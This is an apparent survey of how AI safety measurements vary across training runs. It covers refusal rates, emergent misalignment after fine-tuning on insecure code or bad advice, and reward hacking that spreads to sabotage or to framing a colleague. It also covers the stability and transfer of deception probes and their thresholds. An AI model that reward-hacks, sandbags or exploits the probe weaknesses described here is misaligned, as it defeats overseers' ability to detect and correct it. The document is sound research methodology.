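All 150 models in the main experiment learned to refuse from the same safety data. Chang and colleagues later replaced that data with an equal number of examples from other public sources and retrained models from three of the base models. Two models with the same base model but different safety data correlated at only 0.558, compared with 0.814 for two models with the same safety data but different pretraining runs. The new safety data also roughly halved the average non-refusal rate, from 49% to 25%. The pretraining run matters more than the pretraining data, but these results don't suggest that it matters more than the safety data.

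Part of the change may come from overlap between the training and test data. The original safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak, which also supplied 2,000 of the test prompts. On those prompts, models with different safety data correlated at 0.390. On the other 1,212 prompts, they correlated at 0.821, slightly above the correlation between models from different pretraining runs.

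The models also share one architecture and one post-training procedure, so the 3.44-point error may not apply to other model families. But the gap between models that share a pretraining run and models that share only its data stayed about the same size, at 0.178, with the new safety data.

Automated judging adds more uncertainty, especially about absolute rates. WildGuard labelled 52.8% of responses to jailbreaks as non-refusals. After checking a sample by hand, Chang and colleagues estimated the true figure at 27.8%, because WildGuard had mislabelled many refusals as compliance. If it mislabelled refusals equally often for every model, the correction would roughly halve both the 3.44-point error and the differences between recipes, so comparisons of single models would still put about as many pairs of recipes in the wrong order.

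Two authors also labelled 1,200 responses from four models without seeing the judge's labels. By their labels, models that shared a pretraining run had correlations 0.156 higher than models that shared only a recipe. By the judge's labels for the same responses, the difference was 0.203. The effect therefore does not come only from the judge, although the interval for the difference based on human labels is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294.

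Changing a judge's instructions can affect measured safety more than retraining the model does. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions given to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing only the wording moved the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 points. Using the same judge for every model helps with comparisons only if the judge treats all the models alike, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a case where it did not. Some of their models had learned to answer multiple-choice questions and replied to harmful requests with a single letter. The judge, Llama Guard, labelled many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, so the models seemed less safe when they had actually become less able to answer.

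The evidence about repeated pretraining also comes from small models. Fraser et al. and López-Ávila et al. used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters but repeated only the fine-tuning. Chang et al. compared three model sizes for one data recipe. The correlation between models from different pretraining runs was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at 1 billion. These correlations show no steady trend with size, and the smallest models refused so few jailbreaks that their refusal rates had little room to differ.

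The main obstacle to testing larger models is the computing time that pretraining takes. Chang and colleagues needed about 745 hours on H200 graphics processors to repeat the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with about 30 hours to repeat the post-training. They cite a 2025 project by Madaan and colleagues that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models, differing only in the seed for their initial weights. Each model took about 15,000 hours on older A100 processors. Giving those ten models the same safety training would extend the comparison to models seven times as large without new pretraining.

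## Does misbehaviour caused by training appear in every run?

Misbehaviour caused by training does not always appear in every run. Retraining usually shifts a refusal rate by a few percentage points, but some kinds of training make one copy of a model misbehave broadly and leave another almost unchanged. An average describes such results poorly. The share of runs that misbehave is more useful, but a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of it.

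### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from fine-tuning a model on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. When they asked the model unrelated questions, some of its answers expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world, although the fine-tuning examples contained only code.

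To find out how widely this happens, Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They used two seeds for the open models. With each seed, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 (fully aligned). The effect of the insecure code is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's.

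GPT-4o showed the effect again. On the eight questions from the original study, 7.5% of the insecure copy's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% of the secure copy's. Of the twelve open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (effects of 3.06 and 4.42 points) and Qwen3-235B (1.02 and 1.21 points) showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds. Three showed a significant effect with only one of their two seeds, and six with neither. The remaining model had results for only one seed, which showed no effect.

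### When only one seed gives a significant result

Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect inconsistent in the three models that showed it with only one seed. A significant result next to a non-significant one is weak evidence that the two differ, as the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern argued in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). These results are therefore weak evidence that the seed determined whether the model became misaligned, though the word “inconsistent” suggests that it did. Gelman gave an example in *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019). Suppose two identical experiments give p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Their estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, so they are 1.53 standard errors apart. But the difference between two estimates has a standard error √2 times as large as each one's,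 so the gap is only 1.1 of its own standard errors. Chance alone would often produce a gap that large.

The right test divides the difference between the two seeds' effects by the standard error of that difference. For Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was 0.99 points with the first seed (p = 0.051) and 2.06 with the second (p < 0.001). The first p-value implies a standard error of 0.99/1.95, or 0.51. If the second effect had the same standard error, the standard error of the 1.07-point difference would be 0.51 × √2, or 0.72. The effects would then be 1.5 standard errors apart, which gives a p-value of 0.14. The last column of this table uses the same calculation.

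| Model | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed | Approximate p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | 0.005 |

None of the three "inconsistent" models shows a clear difference between seeds. The clearest difference is in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Schreiber and Goldstein count as unaffected. With 11 pairs of seeds, there is about a 5% chance that at least one pair would differ this much by luck. All the copies completed the same 240 sentences, so comparing them sentence by sentence would be a more sensitive test and might find differences that this rough one misses.

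Mixed results are common even when the seed makes no difference. If an effect is real but so small that each seed's result has only a 50% chance of being significant, half of all pairs of seeds will have one significant result and one non-significant result.

A significant result with one seed is also weak evidence about the training method, because it compares one insecure model with one secure model. With its second seed, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was significantly *better* aligned after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, which is more likely to be luck than a benefit of insecure code. A test of the method would treat each pair of models as a single observation. In such a test, even DeepSeek-V3.1's two large effects give a p-value of 0.11, because two observations are too few to estimate the variation between pairs reliably.

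Schreiber and Goldstein's proposed remedy, stopping fine-tuning early, has the same problem. They tested copies saved during training and called a copy safe if its alignment was not significantly worse than that of the matching secure copy. This test could miss a small effect. The latest safe point also depended on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 of about 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who stopped the second run at step 24 because that was safe in the first would have stopped after the misalignment had appeared.

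### The influence of the data and the questions

Whether emergent misalignment appears depends strongly on the fine-tuning data. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models they tested became significantly misaligned. This may be partly because their benchmark includes questions about safety and harm, which are close to the subject of the training data.

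Other researchers have reproduced the effect with bad advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 26.8% of unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 34.5% after risky financial advice and 27.3% after dangerous sports advice. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, combined the three kinds of advice and rewrote the answers in four styles, including German and Shakespearean English. Averaged across the original and rewritten versions, a 120-billion-parameter model misbehaved in 41% of cases in tests unrelated to the advice. These replications show that the effect persists when the data changes, but they are weaker evidence about seeds, since two models trained on different data may differ because of the data or the seed.

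Seemingly minor features of the data can also affect the result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round of risky advice caused misalignment, as in earlier studies. About 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to remove it, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. Repeating the first experiment with new seeds might not have revealed this, because every run would have used the same mismatched answers.

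As with Jordan's image classifiers, a small test set can make runs look more different than they are. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, which control how much each training step changes the weights. To look for a run that learned the advice as well as another but stayed better aligned, they compared pairs in which the run with the lower training loss also had the better alignment score, and recorded the largest gap.

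On a 100-point scale of harmlessness, that gap was 15.7 points with 24 questions, 4.9 with 100 and 2.1 with 320. The model answered each question 100 times, so the large gap on 24 questions came mostly from the choice of questions, not from random variation in the answers. On all 320 questions the runs averaged about 22 out of 100, and Zhang and colleagues found no schedule that avoided the misalignment. They varied the schedule instead of the seed, but small question sets are common in this field. The original study drew its best-known results from eight questions, and Rao and colleagues also used eight.

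A broader survey, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), covers eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Deception increased fairly consistently across models, while other kinds of misbehaviour varied. The effects had no clear relationship with model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found larger effects in larger models. Each of the 104 combinations of model and dataset used only one seed, and the paper notes that its uncertainty estimates leave out variation between runs.

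### Models that learn to cheat

Reinforcement learning can also lead to broad misbehaviour. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, and behaviour that earns a high reward becomes more likely. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task. For example, a model can appear to pass a programming test by making its program exit before the test runs. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned such tricks also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research.

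The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models in March 2026. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom first trained four models on documents that described three tricks, then ran reinforcement learning on each model with two seeds. All four runs of the two Olmo models learned to cheat, and none of the four runs of the two GPT-OSS models did. The broader misbehaviour was less consistent. In one test, a model acting as a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. Olmo-7B did so 65% of the time with one seed and 39% with the other. If each rate comes from 100 trials, as the round percentages suggest, chance variation between trials would rarely produce a gap that large. Averaged over all tests, the two runs' rates were much closer, at 12.8% and 10.0%.

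Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used more runs. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a set of 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail, and told it about ways to cheat. They tested two possible ways to stop the cheating from leading to wider misbehaviour. One was inoculation prompting, or telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The other was training the model beforehand on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. They ran reinforcement learning five times per condition without the documents and four times per condition with them.

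Inoculation prompting worked, but the documents increased misalignment. Among the runs that learned to cheat, those with neither measure scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, while those with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55. The two groups did not overlap, but comparing one run from each could have shown a gap anywhere from 0.01 to 0.30.

Jose and Stastny used a permutation test on the difference, which measures how often a random division of the same scores would produce a gap as large. There are 126 ways to split nine scores into groups of four and five. Only the actual division puts the four highest scores together, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. Unlike their error bars, which pool evaluation samples from all the runs, this test counts each run once. It still captures only the variation from reinforcement learning, because the four runs appear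 to start from a single model trained on the documents.

The two groups also disagree about inoculation prompting. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit, but they did only one run for each of six prompts, so the disagreement could come from variation between runs, like the spread Jose and Stastny found. It may also be real, because the groups used different models and training problems.

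In some experiments, misbehaviour appears in some runs but not others, so even a good estimate of the average can be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on documents describing a special context, marked by an invented word, in which AI systems may misbehave. They then used reinforcement learning to reward dangerous advice in that context and tested the models outside it. With documents covering three types of misbehaviour, every seed stayed close to zero misalignment. With each narrower set, and with inoculation prompting, the misbehaviour spread outside the context in at least one seed.

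O'Brien and colleagues warn that their averages hide these differences and advise readers to look at the individual runs. If four runs score 0% and a fifth scores 100%, the average of 20% describes none of them. In a related experiment, they rewarded the models for following formatting instructions. That skill improved steadily in every run, so its average was a fair summary.

### Rare failures

Researchers who do only a few training runs can easily miss a failure that occurs once in several hundred. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) looked for such failures by training very small models, called agents, to find their way through simple mazes. Each run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, so they could repeat the training hundreds of times.

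In another case of underspecification, researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed. They then offered each agent a choice between a green line, which had the right shape, and a yellow gem, which had the right colour. Many agents went for the line and others for the gem, and most remained good at navigating. The agents see an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that had learned to find the target in the green channel would probably go for the green line, and one that had learned to use the red channel would probably go for the gem.

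Next they trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects, in 1,000 mazes per pair. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. This matters because a less capable agent would have been easy to spot by its poor performance.

An average would not have revealed Agent-439's behaviour. If 511 agents choose the gem 20% of the time and one chooses it 80% of the time, the average is 20.1%. If one agent in 512 behaves like Agent-439, a researcher who trained five agents would have about a 1% chance of including one, and would need about 1,530 agents for a 95% chance. That rate is uncertain, partly because Ramanauskas and Şimşek searched many measurements for anything unusual, which made it likely that some agent would stand out.

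These agents are far simpler than language models, so the figure cannot be carried over to chatbots. But the arithmetic of rare failures is the same for any method. Suppose each run has an unknown probability p of producing a model that fails a safety test. If runs are independent, the chance that K runs in a row all pass is (1 − p)^K. The largest p for which this chance is still at least 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

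This is the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after K clean runs.

| Clean runs, with no failures | Failure probability could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A method that fails in about 78% of training runs still has a 5% chance of producing two clean runs out of two. When all K runs are clean, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/K for larger K, so halving the bound takes about twice as many runs.

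With only two seeds per model, the chance that another run would show a significant effect remains uncertain. It could be as high as 78% for each of the six models in which Schreiber and Goldstein found no significant effect with either seed, and as low as 22% for each of the two models that showed one with both seeds. These figures ignore the size of the effects. DeepSeek-V3.1's large effects make a future run with no effect less plausible than the count alone suggests.

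The bound also assumes that the test catches every bad model. If the test catches only 80% of them, the bound must be divided by 0.8, so five clean runs leave a failure probability of up to 56%. The bound covers only the stage of training that the researchers repeated, so 29 clean runs of reinforcement learning from one base model set no bound for another base model. Luo and Barber's formal limits on testing a method add to the difficulty when the training data also changes.

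## How much do deception-probe scores change when the probe or the model is retrained?

Refitting a probe on the same model usually changes its AUROC by about 0.01 when the test examples resemble the training examples. On unfamiliar examples the change can be several times larger, and the choice of prompts for building the probe often affects the score more than random variation does. Researchers know much less about the effect of retraining the model. One study compared dishonesty probes across three fine-tuning seeds, in an unusually easy test, and nobody appears to have tested a deception probe across pretraining runs.

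### How a deception probe works

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a deception probe in 2025 that later studies often use as a baseline. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Researchers take short factual statements, such as one about the size of blue whales, and insert each as the model's reply to two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. Because the reply is the same, any difference in the activations comes from the instruction.

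The researchers then record one layer's activations at each token of the reply. They leave out the last five tokens, so that the probe cannot simply learn whether the finished statement is true. Logistic regression finds weights w and a constant b for which

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for activations h recorded under the deceptive instruction and close to 0 for those recorded under the honest one. A penalty on large weights, called regularisation, discourages the probe from fitting accidents of the data. It also limits how far any single training example can move w.

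Researchers test the probe by applying it to new responses and computing the AUROC, the chance that a deceptive response scores higher than an honest one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the probe only on simple facts, yet reported AUROCs above 0.96 on tests in which a model hid insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation (sandbagging).

The same probe design can do much worse on another model. When Natarajan and colleagues built it on Gemma 2 9B, it averaged 0.689 over ten datasets and scored only 0.518 on sandbagging. It scored 0.374 on questions that pressed the model to lie about facts it knew, so it usually ranked honest responses as more deceptive than dishonest ones.

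AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks responses. A monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm, and the threshold can be wrong even when the ranking is good. *Did you lie?* (2026) replicated a 2025 probe trained on contrasting prompts and found a discrepancy in the released code that set its threshold. After a correction, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate, down from at least 96%.

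A claim that a probe is "stable" can refer to any of three experiments.

| Experiment | Model | Probe | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting | Same | Fitted again with new data or a new seed | Does the score depend on chance in building the probe? |
| Retraining and refitting | Retrained | Fitted again on the retrained model | Does the way of building probes work on every run? |
| Transfer | Retrained | Unchanged | Can a developer keep the old probe after updating the model? |

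### Refitting the probe on the same model

Changing the seed alone has almost no effect on a regularised logistic regression probe, because each training set has a single best solution and the fitting software reaches it from any starting point. The seed matters if it also determines which examples the probe is trained on. The seed matters more for probes that are small neural networks, which can reach different solutions from the same data.

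*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) separately measured how much a probe's AUROC varies with the draw of the data and with the probe's seed, in 1,120 combinations of settings. For each combination, the researchers drew the data eight times and trained eight probes on each draw. The median standard deviation of the AUROC was 0.0071 across draws and 0.0081 across seeds. The least stable combinations all had the fewest training examples. The worst, which used 100 examples, had a standard deviation of 0.131 across seeds.

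Other probes vary by similar amounts. *MIRAGE* (2026), which trains logistic probes to detect when a model is encoding its output, reports AUROCs of 0.981, 0.979 and 0.968 for three seeds on its least stable model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), picking the best seed instead of the median one raised the AUROC by 0.011 on average, while the best type of probe beat a simple linear one by 0.109. These probes were not trained to detect deception, but the results suggest that seeds matter less than design choices.

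Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instruction pair, layer, training facts and choice of tokens, and scored them all on held-out responses from three deception datasets. They then estimated how much of the variance in AUROC came from each of these factors, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Source of variance in AUROC | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
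|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts in the training set | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Which tokens the probe reads | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% | 18.4% |

If the AUROCs had an overall standard deviation of 0.10, the Gemma shares would correspond to standard deviations of 0.084 for the instruction pair and 0.016 for the training facts. Two groups could therefore report very different scores for "a deception probe" on the same model because they worded the instructions differently. They can remove this difference in method by using the same prompts.

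The shares also depend on the range of options tested. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 new instruction pairs, seven of them about harmless behaviour such as joking, but tried only three layers on Gemma. Testing a wider range of layers might have increased the share due to layer. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested linear probes on seven models with hidden goals, and the median score ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 across four probe layers.

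None of the variance in the table comes from retraining the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that the 70.6% describes differences between fitted probes. The unexplained 23.6% is not a measure of the effect of random seeds, since it can include interactions, such as an instruction pair that works well only with certain facts.

Choosing the best instruction pair also involves some luck. Natarajan and colleagues split each test dataset in half at random, chose the best of 16 probes on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases and among the top three in 67%. That is far better than chance, but the best probe's score will still tend to be too high if it is measured on the same data used to choose the probe.

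### Scores vary more on unfamiliar data

The small seed effects mostly come from tests that resemble the training data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens as the test data becomes less like the training data. Its probes predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Their score is the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 when they rank answers perfectly by reliability and 0 when the ranking is random. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each probe's score across five training seeds on Llama 3.1 8B.

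| Training data | Middle layer, one test dataset | Last layer, one test dataset | Middle layer, average of three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.58 ± 0.01 |
| Mix of other datasets | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.08 ± 0.12 | 0.31 ± 0.03 |
| Different kind of task | 0.29 ± 0.10 | −0.02 ± 0.18 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |

As the training data became less like the test data, the average score fell and the spread between seeds grew. This is probably because many directions fit the training data almost equally well, as in other cases of underspecification, and the differences between them only show up on unfamiliar data. With the last layer and a different kind of task, the single seed in the original results scored −0.33, far below the five-seed mean of −0.02.

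Averaging over three datasets roughly halved the standard deviation across seeds, from 0.10 to 0.05. If each seed's deviations from the mean were independent across datasets, averaging would reduce the standard deviation to 0.10/√3, or about 0.06. A group that can run only a few seeds can therefore get a steadier estimate by testing on more datasets.

These figures are not AUROCs, and they come from small neural networks that are not used to detect deception. But deception probes are also applied to unfamiliar data, because researchers train them on staged examples and hope to detect real deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), probes scored 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on three new deception scenarios, compared with 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 for probes trained on those scenarios. Seed effects measured on familiar data probably understate the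 uncertainty in scores on new scenarios.

### Retraining the model and fitting a new probe

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-2-2B on correct answers and another on plausible but wrong answers. Zolfaghari then trained a probe to tell the two copies' activations apart, using questions from TruthfulQA that invite common misconceptions, and tested it on school and university exam questions from MMLU. Repeating this with three fine-tuning seeds and a new probe each time gave a mean AUROC of 0.9961, with a standard deviation of 0.0022.

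Such a small spread is partly a result of the AUROC's upper limit of 1. Suppose a probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width for honest and dishonest examples, with averages d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Raising d from 1 to 1.5 lifts the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86, but raising it from 3.5 to 4 lifts it only from 0.993 to 0.998.

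By this formula, Zolfaghari's three AUROCs (0.9944, 0.9952 and 0.9987) correspond to separations of about 3.6, 3.7 and 4.3. If the separation varied as much around an AUROC of 0.80, the scores would run from about 0.73 to 0.86. This is only an illustration, because the separation might vary less for a weaker probe. But Zolfaghari's weaker baseline probes, trained on the model before fine-tuning, also had a wider range of scores than the probes after fine-tuning. They scored between 0.720 and 0.746 in the three runs, although the model was the same each time.

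The high score may also have little to do with dishonesty. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Fine-tuning evidently leaves a trace that a probe can detect whatever the data contain. The direction of this trace was largely different from that of the honesty signal, but comparing directions has limited power as a check when the scores are this close to 1.

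When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 across all models and seeds. The probe had apparently learned something tied to the wording. Zolfaghari calls the behaviour "synthetic dishonesty", because the training rewards wrong answers and gives no evidence that the model knows the right ones. We can therefore infer little from this result about how stable a probe for strategic deception would be.

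Probes commonly get near-perfect scores on data similar to their training data, but often do not score as well on other data. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each of their ten datasets and tested it on the rest, getting AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of them. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on an unusual form of lying scored above 0.95 on that form and about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements.

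*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fine-tuned 30 versions of one model, each to play a different character, and fitted a new truth probe on each version. All 30 probes were between 95.9% and 96.5% accurate. Their weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the original probe's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The versions differed in their training data rather than their seeds, and the probes detected factual truth, which is easier than detecting an intention to deceive.

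All these experiments started from one pretrained model. The closest evidence on new pretraining runs is about refusal. Chang and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each of 12 models, built from three pretraining runs with four post-training seeds each. A refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Projecting a prompt's activations onto this direction gives a score, much as a probe does.

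The scores of jailbreak prompts had average correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 between models that shared a pretraining run and 0.42 to 0.67 between models from different runs on the same data, even though each model had its own computed direction. If deception probes behave similarly, two refitted probes could have the same AUROC and still flag different responses.

### Moving a probe to an updated model

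A probe often still works after developers fine-tune its model or otherwise update it without repeating the pretraining. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), a truth probe fitted on the base version of Mistral 7B classified statements about cities with 95.8% accuracy when applied to the instruction-tuned version. A probe fitted on the instruction-tuned version reached 95.9%. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests also still worked after distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs.

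Probes transfer less well at some positions in the text. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes for a text's authorship between base and post-trained models. The probes lost little accuracy on the text itself but more at the point where the model forms its answer. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the score of a probe that was not refitted fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, while the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. About half of the loss therefore came from keeping the old probe.

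After a model is retrained, a probe may still rank examples well even though its old threshold no longer works. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a probe to recognise whether a problem's answer can be derived from the information given, where a positive score means that it can. Across ten reinforcement-learning runs, the unchanged probe still had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. But the average score of unsolvable problems became positive in every run, between +2 and +13, so the original cutoff of zero no longer separated them from solvable ones, which averaged +22 to +27. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found a similar problem with safety probes. Refitting the probe after an update typically changed the AUROC by no more than 0.01, but the old threshold no longer gave the intended false-alarm rate. A developer who checks only the AUROC after an update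 would miss this failure.

### Moving a probe to a new pretraining run

Reusing a probe is harder after a new pretraining run, because two networks can do the same computation in different internal coordinates. Suppose a rotation R turns every activation vector h into Rh, and the weights that read those activations are rotated to match. The network's outputs stay the same, but a probe with weights w now computes w·(Rh) instead of w·h, which can be very different. The probe would need weights Rw to recover its original scores, because (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h.

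*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) argues that independently trained language models differ roughly by a rotation of their activations. McCann compared nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters, pretrained with different seeds. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that learns a dictionary of directions for reconstructing activations, on one of them. On the other models, from the middle layers onward, its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. McCann then ran the same text through both models in a pair and fitted the rotation that best aligned their activations. With that rotation, the dictionary explained 85 to 99% of the variance.

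Good reconstruction is weak evidence that the individual directions mean the same thing in both models. In a smaller network that McCann also studied, the dictionary explained 94 to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. In the Pythia models, the activity of matching dictionary entries correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average after the rotation, up from almost zero. McCann also tested steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Without the rotation, vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers did not work in other models, and they disturbed those models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's.

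Chang and colleagues made a similar comparison for refusal. The average cosine between refusal directions was 0.947 for models that shared a pretraining run and −0.021 for models from different runs. The 0.947 is close to the average of 0.96 that *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports for directions estimated by resampling the prompts on a single model. Two random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the refusal directions of separate pretraining runs were no more alike than random ones.

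They then tested whether a refusal direction from one run also controls refusal in another. Removing a model's own refusal direction from its weights raised its average non-refusal rate on plain harmful requests from 26% to 94%, while removing another run's direction had almost no effect. When they first applied a fitted rotation to the other run's direction, removing it produced on average 90% of the increase from removing the model's own direction, and 11 of the 12 models met a success criterion set in advance. With a rotation fitted on mismatched prompts, removing it produced only 4% of that increase.

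The rotation may be less general than those results suggest. About half the activations used to fit it came from formatting tokens that every prompt shares. When Chang and colleagues left these out, the rotated directions aligned poorly with those of one of the three base models. They conclude that a rotation can transfer a working refusal direction to another run, but they do not conclude that the result is the same direction the other model uses.

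Truth probes can still work after an even larger change. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used a linear map fitted on neutral text to move truthfulness and sentiment probes between three models from different families. The probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance. For example, if a model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.90, a transferred probe that kept 85% of the part above 0.5 would have an AUROC of 0.84.

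Deception probes don't seem to have had the same test, so it is unknown whether they carry over between pretraining seeds, with or without a rotation. Suitable models already exist. The PolyPythias base models from van der Wal and colleagues suit truth probes better than probes built from instructions. Chang and colleagues have published their post-trained models, which can follow an instruction to be honest or deceptive. Researchers could fit a probe on one pretraining run and score it on the others unchanged, after a rotation, and after refitting. A test on models of 1 billion parameters or fewer would show whether the probe's direction carries over, but such models may be too weak for the strategic deception that the probes are meant to catch.

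## How is sensitivity to a single training example defined?

Learning theorists measure this sensitivity by running a training method on two training sets that differ in one example and comparing the resulting models. A method has leave-one-out stability if removing one example barely changes the model's loss, and replace-one stability if replacing one example with a new one barely changes it. Some definitions limit the average change, and others limit the largest possible change. A new sample of training data replaces every example, so the effect of replacing one is a natural starting point for working out how much new data can change a safety score.

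### Removing and replacing an example

Let the training set S consist of examples z₁ to zₙ, drawn independently from the same source. Let A(S) be the model that the training method A produces from S, leaving the seed aside for now. The loss ℓ(A(S), z) measures how badly that model does on an example z. For instance, the loss could be 1 if the model complies with a harmful request and 0 if it refuses. Write S∖i for the training set without zᵢ, and Sⁱ for the training set with zᵢ replaced by a fresh example z′. The two kinds of change in the loss at z are

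leave-one-out: |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)|

replace-one: |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z)|

The sample mean is one of the simplest methods. Suppose 1,000 annotators rate a chatbot's reply as safe (1) or unsafe (0), and the method returns the average rating, 0.7. Removing one of the 1s lowers the average to 699/999, or about 0.6997. Replacing that 1 with a 0 instead lowers the average to 0.699, a change of 0.001, or 1/n. With ratings between 0 and 1, no single removal or replacement can change the average by more than 1/n.

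Any replacement is a removal followed by an addition. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, used this to relate the two kinds of stability. By the triangle inequality,

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z)| ≤ |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| + |ℓ(A(S∖i), z) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z)|

Both terms on the right are leave-one-out changes, because removing z′ from Sⁱ also gives S∖i. So if removing any one example changes the loss by at most β, replacing one changes it by at most 2β. This bound can be loose. For the sample mean, it is 2/n, which is twice the true maximum.

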